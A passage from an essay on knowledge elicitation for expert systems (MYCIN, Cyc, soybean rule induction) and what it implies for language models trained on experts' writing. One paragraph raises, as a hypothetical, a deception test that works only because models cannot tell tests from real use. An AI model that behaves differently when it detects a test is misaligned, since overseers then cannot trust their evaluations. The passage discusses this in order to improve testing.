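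Still, knowledge engineers had reason to worry, because they often judged a rule by whether it sounded sensible. In *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) tested elicitation on people who knew nothing about the subject and who still produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A plausible set of rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules came from expertise. Running the rules on cases, as the MYCIN group did, is a much better check.

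### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of a report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it. In their account, people can report what they are currently paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem reports the contents of that memory more or less directly. Someone who explains the solution later must retrieve it from long-term memory, and can only guess about anything they never paid attention to. Many of the false reports that Nisbett and Wilson described would be guesses of this sort.

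Ericsson and Simon found support in an experiment that their opponents had also used. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The solution was to put a weight on one and swing it like a pendulum. Maier gave some people a hint by setting a cord swinging, and many later failed to mention it. But only people who described the solution as arriving in a single step forgot the hint. Similarly, people who solved block puzzles while thinking aloud sometimes reported a sudden insight, but the recordings showed that they had been approaching the solution gradually.

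The same theory predicts where thinking aloud will fail. As practice makes a process automatic, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people learned pairs of words using a linking word, and those who practised for ten extra rounds were less likely to report using the link. People also tend to fall silent when a problem demands all their attention, and chess grandmasters often don't mention information that lets them recognise a good move at once. Thinking aloud should therefore reveal most about problems that are new to the expert but not overwhelming, and least about the fluent, routine judgement that the knowledge engineer often wants.

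### Control without an explanation

Psychologists at Oxford tested whether people could acquire a skill without being able to answer questions about it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simple computer simulations. One was a sugar factory, in which the player set the number of workers and tried to keep output at a target. The following equation governed the factory:

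$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$$

Here *P* is sugar output in thousands of tons, *W* is the workforce in hundreds, and *t* is the current turn. *P* and *W* both had to stay between 1 and 12, and the program usually added a small random change. The factory is hard to understand because its output depends on the previous output. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the player hires 900 workers to reach 9,000. Leaving aside the random change, output jumps to 12,000 tons. If the player keeps the same 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000.

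Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through what they were doing.

Stranger still, people who controlled the factory better tended to answer the questions worse. Some psychologists took this as evidence for two separate ways of learning, one conscious and one not. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offered a simpler explanation. Berry was one of the original experimenters. Good players spend most of the game near the target, so they see fewer combinations of workforce and output than bad players, who move all over the range. The questions covered the whole range, which gave bad players an advantage.

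In the first test, 38 students had two blocks of 30 turns each. Within a block, they saw between 9 and 28 of the 144 possible combinations. Across two experiments, better control was associated with seeing fewer combinations and better answers with seeing more, although both effects depended on the conditions. The negative relationship between control and answers is therefore poor evidence for a separate unconscious system. However, the number of combinations seen does not explain why instruction improved people's answers without improving their control.

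Dienes and Berry (1997) describe the same kind of gap in other tasks. For example, people can learn to classify strings of letters by an artificial grammar without being able to fully state any rules they might be using. An expert may likewise perform well without being able to state a rule, and a novice who learns the expert's rules may still do the task badly.

### Comparing elicitation techniques

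Other techniques might recover more than interviews do. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) reviews a series of comparisons that researchers at Nottingham University began in the 1980s. Two of the techniques, structured interviews and protocol analysis, were fairly natural for an expert. In protocol analysis, the expert thinks aloud while working on a case, and the engineer later extracts rules from the transcript. Two others, card sorts and laddering, were more contrived. In a card sort, the expert sorts cards labelled with the names of objects into piles and explains the basis for each pile. In laddering, the engineer builds a hierarchy by asking for the broader and narrower categories around each concept.

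Burton and colleagues tried all four techniques on eight experts in flint tools and eight in pottery. Each expert used one natural technique followed by one contrived technique. To measure efficiency, the researchers converted everything into if-then rules, counted the clauses, and divided by the time spent on the session and transcription. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, although it was in common use. The contrived techniques did well and tended to bring out knowledge that the natural ones had missed.

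This scoring favours techniques whose results already look like rules. Protocol analysis eventually yielded a lot of knowledge, some of it hard to obtain any other way, but turning the transcripts into rules took a long time. So the result is compatible with Ericsson and Simon's view that thinking aloud is relatively trustworthy, though a project with a fixed budget might still do better with card sorting.

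None of the techniques got everything from one person. In an experiment with 32 geology students, the researchers compared the results with a reference body of knowledge about identifying rocks. An individual student's sessions covered only about 30% of it, even though the students who worked through cases aloud made very few wrong identifications. The group as a whole covered it well. Shadbolt and colleagues caution that students may not behave like experts, but experts are few, and there is usually no higher authority to check them against.

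Pooling worked because different students left out different things. It would not recover a step that everyone omits, such as one that has become automatic for the whole profession.

The rules extracted from an expert also depend on the knowledge engineer. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987), two knowledge engineers independently extracted rules from the same sessions with experts on lighting for factory inspection. They disagreed on some of the rules and resolved their differences by discussion. This fits Shaw and Gaines's view that the engineer and the expert build a model together.

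### What a scientific paper leaves out

Experts and engineers can both miss knowledge that everyone in a field takes for granted. Contributors to a 1987 handbook on elicitation, quoted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, admitted they could not tell whether they had extracted everything from their transcripts. They were least confident about common sense and general problem-solving strategies, which an expert "may not think to mention".

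Collins found a similar problem among physicists. In the early 1970s he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The physicists had relevant training and could read published descriptions of the laser. Yet none of the laboratories he studied got one working from written sources alone, or with help only from a go-between who had not built one. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser, usually over some time, but even this contact did not guarantee success.

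One of the missing details was that the lead from the capacitor to one of the electrodes had to be short, which the early builders did not realise. Those who copied the layout of a working laser got a short lead anyway, but others rearranged the parts in a way that looked harmless, and their lasers failed. The need for a short lead was relational tacit knowledge, which physicists could write down once they understood the effect. Before then, a builder could have got the lead right from a photograph of the working laser by copying even the details that seemed irrelevant.

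Collins found a longer delay in a study he published in 2001. A group in Moscow had measured how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating, a property that matters for detecting gravitational waves. For about 20 years, Western laboratories could not match the Russian figures, and some researchers doubted them. Physicists from Glasgow succeeded after working with members of the Moscow group. Among other things, they learned how to choose and grease the fine thread that held the crystal. One of the Russians greased it with grease from his own skin. Working together also convinced the Glasgow physicists that the measurement was possible, so they persisted when their first attempts failed.

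These case studies cover a few laboratories working on difficult, new techniques, and most published methods are probably easier to copy. But much of what a language model can learn about research comes from papers, which omit the sort of detail that delayed these physicists.

Collins also worked on an expert system himself, a program that gave advice on growing semiconductor crystals. *Where's the Expertise?* (1985), which he wrote with Green and Draper, divides a crystal grower's knowledge into facts and formal rules, rules of thumb, manual and perceptual skills, and cultural skills. A program could store the facts and rules, but the user had to supply the rest. Advice that was clear to another crystal grower might be useless to a beginner. By this reasoning, any successful expert system depends partly on the expertise of its users. MYCIN's users, for instance, were doctors who already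 knew how to examine a patient and describe the findings.

All these studies concern laboratory technique, but research also involves deciding what to test. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, Feldon (2010) had psychology researchers with different amounts of expertise design a simulated experiment, analyse the data and explain how they were solving the problem. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more common when their thinking was more abstract, such as when they were building a mental model or assessing the situation. If the same is true of alignment researchers, their accounts of how they choose a research question, which developers need most, would be the least reliable.

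Even an accurate account from one researcher would leave out what the rest of the field knows. Gaines argues in *Social and Cognitive Processes in Knowledge Acquisition* that expertise belongs to a professional community more than to an individual. Experts keep learning from new problems, colleagues, journals and conferences, and their disagreements help the field advance. He therefore recommended that builders use groups of experts and preserve conflicting opinions, which could also show users where the field's knowledge ran out. The MYCIN group had instead appointed one "czar" to keep its rules consistent, which made the program easier to run but removed the signs of disagreement.

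### What knowledge engineers counted as knowledge

From the mid-1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years observing engineers in AI laboratories, mainly one that specialised in expert systems. She published her main findings in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers treated knowledge as something that individuals hold in their heads, consciously and in a form close to rules. They preferred interviewing an expert to watching one at work. When elicitation went badly, they tended to blame the expert or the inefficiency of talking to people, and they rarely questioned their idea of knowledge.

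Forsythe noticed the same habit in how the knowledge engineers described their own jobs. They told her that their real work was solving problems and writing code, but she saw them spend much of their time in meetings, answering messages, teaching and keeping the laboratory running. They left these activities out because they did not count them as work, and she argued that they left the equivalent activities out of their models of experts.

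Her evidence came from a small number of laboratories, so it may not describe the whole field. MYCIN's builders, for example, used patient records and journals as well as interviews. But R1 gives her some support. The rules that experts had given McDermott did not cover the factories' usual way of handling incomplete orders, and the programmers learned of it only after R1 was in use. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation methods, similarly found that builders often gave too much weight to textbooks and to experts' own claims about how they solved problems.

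### The Dreyfus brothers' objection

Forsythe thought that engineers were looking for knowledge in too few places. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, went further and argued that much expertise is not made of rules. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed fixed by a rule. A competent driver chooses a plan and works out how to follow it. An expert with long experience simply sees what to do, because the situation resembles earlier ones.

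In their view, an expert who has to supply rules goes back to the ones beginners learn. The knowledge engineer writes these down, and the resulting program may become competent but not expert. They cite flight instructors who taught students to scan their instruments in a fixed order. Measurements of the instructors' eye movements showed that they did not follow that order themselves. The brothers also had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play fast games against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own, which suggests that he was not choosing his moves by conscious calculation.

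Herbert Simon explained the same facts differently. He thought intuition was recognition. A chess master has learned tens of thousands of patterns, each linked to a promising move, but cannot list them. These links have the form of if-then rules, so a program could in principle contain them, although interviewing the master would never reveal them all. The Dreyfus brothers denied that recognising a similar situation is just matching a list of features. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy wrote in 2009 that chess masters also calculate ahead when they have time, which the five-stage account underplays.

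MYCIN also counts against the brothers' conclusion, because it performed about as well as specialists by using stated rules. So a program can match experts' results on a narrow task without working the way they do. The brothers' objection is stronger for broad tasks, where nobody can list the relevant features in advance. It also has less force against machines that learn from recorded behaviour, which don't depend on the rules that experts state.

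### The return of elicitation

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies again paid large numbers of specialists to write down what they know. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and others for this work, reported in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Some specialists write demonstrations, which developers use for imitation training. Others write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging the answer to a particular task.

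In a common design, the specialist gives each criterion a number of points, which can be negative for a serious mistake. A language model then decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion *i* is worth *p*ᵢ points, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}$$

Suppose a medical rubric gives 8 points for advising emergency care and 4 for asking when the symptoms began, and takes away 6 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that advises emergency care but also recommends the unsafe dose scores (8 − 6)/12, or about 0.17. Developers use such scores to test models and to reward them in training.

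A rubric is in effect a small knowledge base, and the language model acts as the inference engine. Because the model can interpret ordinary sentences, nobody has to translate the criteria into code. But specialists still have to think of them, and the old difficulties have reappeared. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study in 2025 of a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made it hard to design criteria. Some were uneasy about putting their knowledge into training data. When the developers ran short of expert examples, they used data augmentation to produce more.

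Seeing actual answers helps people write criteria, just as seeing MYCIN's mistakes helped doctors write rules. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners developing criteria for judging language models' output. They kept revising their criteria as they graded, because some requirements became clear only when an answer violated them. A rubric that a specialist writes before seeing any answers is therefore likely to be incomplete.

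An older experiment reviewed by Ericsson and Simon measured how much of a person's judgement is lost when they write it down. People learned to sort items by whether they fitted a concept, and wrote down the rules they were using. A week later, they sorted the items again using their written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The writers' new sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own original sorting, so they had evidently known something they did not write down. The loss was small, since all the sortings agreed fairly well, but the concepts were also much simpler than a medical judgement.

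Two evaluations that OpenAI published in 2025 measured how well a model applies criteria that experts have written. For HealthBench, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI tested whether a model agreed with doctors about which answers met the criteria, using a set that several doctors had agreed were important. The model scored 0.71, where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. This was roughly as good as a typical doctor. PaperBench tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, written with the help of the papers' authors, contained 8,316 items in total. The best automated grader scored 0.83 out of 1 when compared with human grading.

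These figures show that a model can apply a written criterion about the way a specialist would, but not whether the criteria together capture the specialist's overall opinion. A doctor might agree with every tick on the list and still think the answer poor because of something the list left out.

Another OpenAI evaluation, GDPval (2025), came closer to testing overall opinions. Professionals from 44 occupations compared whole pieces of work, such as legal briefs and engineering plans, without knowing who or what had produced them. Two professionals agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. But this grader was a model trained to predict the professionals' choices, so its score does not measure how much of their judgement could be written down in a rubric.

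To measure that, researchers would have to ask specialists to write rubrics and then rank whole pieces of work, and compare those rankings with the rubrics' scores. For alignment research, they would also have to check whether the rankings are right, because specialists may agree with one another on fuzzy questions and still be wrong.

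## Why expert systems failed at the edges of their domains

A rule that an expert had stated correctly could still fail on a case slightly different from the ones the expert had in mind. Brittleness is this kind of abrupt failure, often without warning, on cases just outside those a system's builders planned for. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect when they had reached their limits.

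These weaknesses had several causes. Expert systems had no concepts for things outside their field and did not check whether a case belonged to it. Their rules also recorded what to do but not why. Considering these causes separately is useful because a later kind of system may remove one and keep the others.

### The cholera patient

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, noted that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN asked many questions about each patient, but it could not compare one patient's infection with another's, so it would have been difficult to make it learn from experience.

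If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that the damaged intestines lose a dangerous amount of fluid while the antibiotic is working. The patient also needs treatment for the diarrhoea.

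MYCIN could not have worked this out, because it did not predict what would happen to a patient. Its rules went straight from the facts of the case to the recommended drugs. A doctor could not ask it what might go wrong with penicillin, or when the patient was likely to go home. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program. McCarthy also doubted that anyone could easily add the ability to make such predictions. The methods he knew of described an event by the new situation it produced, and they did not cover two processes happening at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the body loses fluid.

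The program also gave no sign that the case was unsuitable. McCarthy contrasts this with Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. When a user typed the name of a bacterium that was not on its list, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This was fairly safe, because the doctor could see that the program could not help. The cholera case was more dangerous because the bacterium was on the list. MYCIN had all the information its rules required, but no rule covered the fact that made the case different. A certainty factor would not have helped, since it did not measure whether the rules suited the patient.

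McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some thought so, provided that someone kept it up to date with new drugs and diseases. Others said it was not close to usable outside experiments, because it could not detect cases beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this view partly reflected programmers' low opinion of users, since a doctor would presumably know that cholera patients need more than an antibiotic. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. But this relies on the doctor to detect unsuitable cases, and a system meant to work without an expert has no one to do that.

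### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay that April asking why one of the system's simplest rules was so hard to understand. The rule prohibited prescribing tetracycline to young children. Clancey knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct. He later worked on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that the rules lacked the explanations students needed.

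Clancey's analysis of MYCIN's tetracycline rule appeared in 1983. The edited version, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the rule's age limit as eight years and explains the reasoning behind it. Tetracycline settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. People do not want black teeth, so a doctor should avoid giving the drug to young children. MYCIN's rule included only the child's age and the prohibition, without the reasoning that connects them.

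When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey concluded that they were not silently going through the intermediate steps behind the rules. The steps are the same for every child, so a doctor treating ordinary patients has no reason to think about them. Skipping them makes the doctor faster and does no harm unless the patient is unusual.

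MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but not the reason for it, which is that the drug can discolour their teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can see that the rule should be broken when a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the drug most likely to cure it. MYCIN applied the rule equally to mild and deadly infections. A programmer could have added an exception for deadly infections, but somebody would have had to think of that exception, and every other one, in advance.

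Clancey's second example is *Coccidioides*, an organism from California's San Joaquin Valley that can cause meningitis. Doctors expected to find it in people who had been to the valley, but it then appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried it to them. A rule based on travel to the valley would have pointed away from the correct diagnosis. An expert who understood that travel mattered only because it exposed people to the organism could see that the wind had also exposed them.

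A conclusion copied from an expert is therefore reliable only where the unstated reason for it still applies. This matters for extending a system as well as for handling odd cases. If chemists developed a related antibiotic that did not settle in bone, a programmer could not tell from the rule against giving tetracycline to children whether to forbid the new drug too. Someone who knew that the rule exists because tetracycline discolours children's teeth could answer at once, and could also extend the ban to an unrelated drug with the same effect.

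Some of the conditions in MYCIN's rules had no medical purpose. One rule says that alcoholism makes certain bacteria more likely causes of meningitis, but only if the patient is over 17. Its writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so they added the age limit to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking. The rule does not distinguish this condition from the medical evidence. When Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original rule writers to find out what the conditions were for. The meanings of some terms had also changed over time. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. This did not make MYCIN's answers worse, but it made the rules harder to change.

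Writing down a reason next to each rule would help, but the reason can be wrong even when the rule is right. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research discredited this explanation, yet the sign is still useful. Someone who used the explanation to extend the rule could easily make mistakes. Explanations also have no clear stopping point. The tetracycline rule is explained by discoloured teeth, which are explained by the way the drug settles in bone, which is eventually explained by the theory of chemical bonds.

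By 1993 Clancey preferred to justify a rule by recording what had gone wrong with the previous version, so that later builders could see what problem the rule was supposed to solve. He no longer thought of a justification as an objective proof that the rule was correct.

### Cyc and common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat thought that giving programs the general knowledge people fall back on would cure their brittleness, and he began the Cyc project in 1984 to do this. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quote McCarthy on brittleness and argue that the same large store of knowledge would also make new knowledge easier to add, because a person entering a new fact could copy a similar entry and change the details.

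Lenat and his colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical rule under which the program concludes that a patient has a symptom if a doctor asks about it and the patient says yes. The rule looks sensible to human readers only because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. To the program these are arbitrary labels, and the rule could just as well be written as "if F083 of A, B and C gives D, then F002 holds of B and C", so the program cannot infer that the patient might be lying.

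Cyc would have approached the rule by asking the expert what kind of thing an interview question is. The expert would link it to the general idea of asking, which Cyc already connected to communicating and remembering. Communicating requires, for example, that the listener understands the message and the speaker wants to convey it. By reversing these requirements, Cyc could list exceptions to the rule, such as a patient who misunderstood the question, did not want to tell the truth or remembered wrongly, without anyone having to think of them for this particular rule. However, the example covers a small, hand-picked piece of knowledge, and Lenat and his colleagues note that the program could go on generating less and less likely exceptions.

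The team planned to get the knowledge from a one-volume encyclopedia, by entering both the facts stated in its articles and the unstated knowledge needed to understand them. For example, a reader told that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened will infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, mostly one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, entering them would take about 150 person-years. Each article initially required dozens of new pieces of common sense, but the team guessed that this would eventually fall to about one for every ten articles.

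Lenat (1995) describes Cyc's hand-entered knowledge as a critical mass that would let the system collect more by reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s. He also says that he and Mary Shepherd knew from the start that they had little chance of success. According to a summary quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), he had predicted that Cyc would also carry out scientific experiments on its own.

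*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that by 2023 Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written assertions, which had taken 2,000 person-years. This is about 13 times the original estimate for the encyclopedia, although the 2,000 person-years covered a larger job. Adding people did not speed the work up much, because bigger teams generally got less done in total.

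Reasoning with so much knowledge was difficult too. Cyc had a general program for drawing logical conclusions, which it used when nothing else worked. The program ran out of time on more than a million attempts in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 reasoning programs, each specialised for a particular kind of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. Although Cyc was intended to get past the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the team went back to interviewing experts when it was too slow at a new task, showing them its reasoning and asking how they avoided so many steps.

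Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing from an organisation chart showing that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc could infer that they knew each other, an obvious step of the kind that earlier expert systems could not take. But a few examples chosen by the company are weak evidence of how well Cyc handled unfamiliar cases in general.

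Later verdicts on Cyc differ. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence, though the company's secrecy makes this harder to judge. Marcus had written about Cyc with Lenat and was sympathetic to the project, but in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023* he calls it neither a success nor a failure. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers still have not settled how far a program can get without common sense, and that much of the progress on Cyc's intended uses, such as translation and speech understanding, came from other methods, including neural networks. It still calls for a public store of checked knowledge for tasks such as calculating income tax, where accuracy and transparency matter.

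Cyc's results were disappointing, but Lenat seems to have been at least partly right that expert systems were brittle because they lacked everyday knowledge. Language models later acquired very broad everyday knowledge and became far more flexible than expert systems. The weak point was his plan to write so much of that knowledge down by hand.

### Causal models and learning

Other researchers tried to put the missing reasons into the program. In the mid-1980s the Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels and others began to describe "second-generation" expert systems, which combined quick rules with a model of cause and effect in the field. The program tried its rules first. If they failed, it reasoned from the causal model and could then save the result as a new rule.

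Some of this work grew directly out of MYCIN, whose rules mixed medical knowledge with diagnostic strategy. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe how they separated the two for teaching. NEOMYCIN stated a general strategy once, such as following up the unusual causes of a disease, and listed those causes separately. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype program for explaining medical conclusions and examined what causal reasoning could contribute to such explanations.

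Clancey did not want causal models to replace the rules altogether. Doctors often cannot observe the steps of an infection, and they may work out how an organism entered the body only after identifying it. In his account, doctors reason about causes when a symptom is strange or to check that a diagnosis makes sense, and a student who always started from causes would be slow. A causal model would also not settle the tetracycline case on its own. It could predict that one choice would discolour the child's teeth and that the other might be fatal, but somebody would still have to specify which outcome was worse.

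Making everything explicit can also make a program brittle in new ways. NEOMYCIN had a general instruction to start with broad questions. Clancey considered what would happen if its builders replaced that instruction with the exact conditions for asking broad questions first, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the finding being rare. The program would then need data on how rare the finding was and whether the doctor was in a hurry. It would also stop asking broad questions in other situations where they might have helped.

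John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed in *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) that programs should learn their own rules. His proposal was an early form of outcome training. In his design, each rule has a strength, and the rules that match the current situation compete to act. When an action succeeds, the rule responsible gains strength and passes some of it back to the earlier rules that led to the action. The program then makes new rules by combining parts of strong ones. Such a program can adjust to changes in its environment that nobody predicted. But it needs feedback on its actions, and a program that learned about antibiotics in this way would have to make many mistakes on patients.

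### How far the diagnosis applies to language models

Language models have largely overcome the limited vocabulary of expert systems. Their training text covers cholera, dehydration and death, and much of it gives the reason for a rule along with the rule. Lenat and Marcus still called language models brittle in 2023. In their example, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they then asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know.

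Leading models now make far fewer mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

Random mistakes could also explain the fall, even if small changes in a question don't confuse the models. A model that makes random mistakes 3% of the time would get five questions in a row right only about 86% of the time, even if all five were equally easy for it. For someone relying on the answers, the source of the inconsistency may matter less than its size. A research project can involve hundreds of simple judgements, and one correct answer is not good evidence that a model will get the next similar question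 right.

The remaining mistakes are concentrated in vision. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that some model had already got wrong, which could exaggerate the gap between models and people. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), which aimed to establish that its questions were easy for people without relying on how models performed, also found consistent weaknesses across its 2,876 visual questions. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning that 30 adults also took, models most often erred by misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the image. Models thus still lack some everyday visual knowledge, roughly where McCarthy would have expected a gap, since people rarely need to describe in words what they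 can all see.

Expert systems also failed to signal when a case was beyond them, and language models vary widely in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

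These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so they do not show how often it is wrong overall. If one model could not answer 10 questions in 100 and guessed on 59% of those, it would give about six wrong answers. A model that could not answer 60 and guessed on 11% of those would give about seven. Even so, the spread from 4% to 59% shows that language models can avoid frequent guessing. Frequent guessing also does not disappear as models improve. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed more often.

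Rarely guessing on factual questions would not have saved the cholera patient. A model can detect that it does not remember a date or a name, much as MYCIN detected an unfamiliar bacterium. Detecting that a familiar method does not suit the case is harder, because each part of the case may look normal.

The same difficulty arises when researchers state a conclusion without its reasons. Suppose alignment researchers regularly recommend a certain test for deception, and the test works only because current models cannot distinguish it from real use. If the researchers seldom mention this assumption, a model trained to imitate their papers will learn to recommend the test, and may keep recommending it for a new system that can distinguish tests from real use. A language model has a better chance than MYCIN of avoiding this mistake, because the assumption may appear elsewhere in its training data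 and the model can reason about whether it still holds. But the imitation loss rewards predicting what researchers usually write, and in most of the papers the recommendation would be correct. Neither Kelly and colleagues' consistency scores nor the guessing rates measure whether a model would change its recommendation when the assumption fails. Researchers could test this by giving the model cases in which the reason for a standard recommendation no longer applies, as Clancey did with the sick child.

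## Learning from records of what experts do

Experts can often make decisions that they cannot explain. From the 1970s, some researchers therefore collected examples of experts' decisions instead of asking them for rules. A program then searched for rules that fitted the examples, a method called rule induction. Other researchers recorded people controlling simulated aircraft and cranes and trained programs to copy them, which was the start of behavioural cloning.

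### The soybean study

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared rules written from experts' explanations with rules learned from their decisions. They used 630 cases of diseased soybean plants, covering 15 diseases. Each case listed 35 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves, stem and seeds. An induction program learned one set of rules from 290 of the cases. The researchers wrote the other set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnosed disease, then tested both sets on the remaining 340 cases.

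The pathologists' rules needed a fairly elaborate notation, because some symptoms mattered more than others. Significant symptoms made up 80% of a disease's score and confirmatory ones 20%. If a plant had all the significant symptoms of powdery mildew but only half the confirmatory ones, the disease scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program offered the disease with the highest score and any others within 0.2 of it.

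Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give the results for the 340 cases.

| Result | Pathologists' rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Diseases offered per case | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The induced rules agreed with the pathologists' decisions more often than the pathologists' own explanations did, as one would expect if the experts had left out part of what they knew. These figures do not mean that the program was better than the pathologists, because pathologists had also supplied the correct answers.

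But the comparison favoured induction in some ways. The program's training and test cases came from the same collection, while the pathologists were describing soybean diseases in general. The researchers had also assumed the 80% and 20% weights. The pathologists' rules nearly always listed the correct disease, and their mistakes were mostly in ranking it, so poor weights could explain part of the gap.

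The data also had problems. Marion Edwards, of the University of Buckingham, analysed the public copy around 1990, and Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on her notes. In 144 cases the stem was listed as normal although the plant had fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. For one leaf disease, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, but the induced rule required normal or low. Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules, although her copy may have differed from the original data. Correcting the contradictions hardly changed her own results. The high score for induction seems more reliable, because a different learning method listed in *Large Soybean Database* (1988) reached 97.1% with the same numbers of training and test cases.

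The induced rules scored well on these cases but could still fail on others. Purple seed stain is a disease that turns soybeans purple, yet a plant could satisfy its induced rule by having normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, whatever the seeds' colour. This was enough to separate the disease from the others in the collection, but it would also have matched a new disease that turned the seeds green.

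### The argument over induction

In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield doubted that induction could avoid the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. He asked why experts who cannot explain what they know should be able to choose a set of examples that covers it. Someone also has to decide which features to record, and an expert may not know which ones matter.

Bloomfield tested a commercial induction program called Expert-Ease on ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line *y* = *x*. Expert-Ease divided the graph into blocks that fitted the ten points instead of finding the obvious rule. It would have labelled any new point by the block it fell in.

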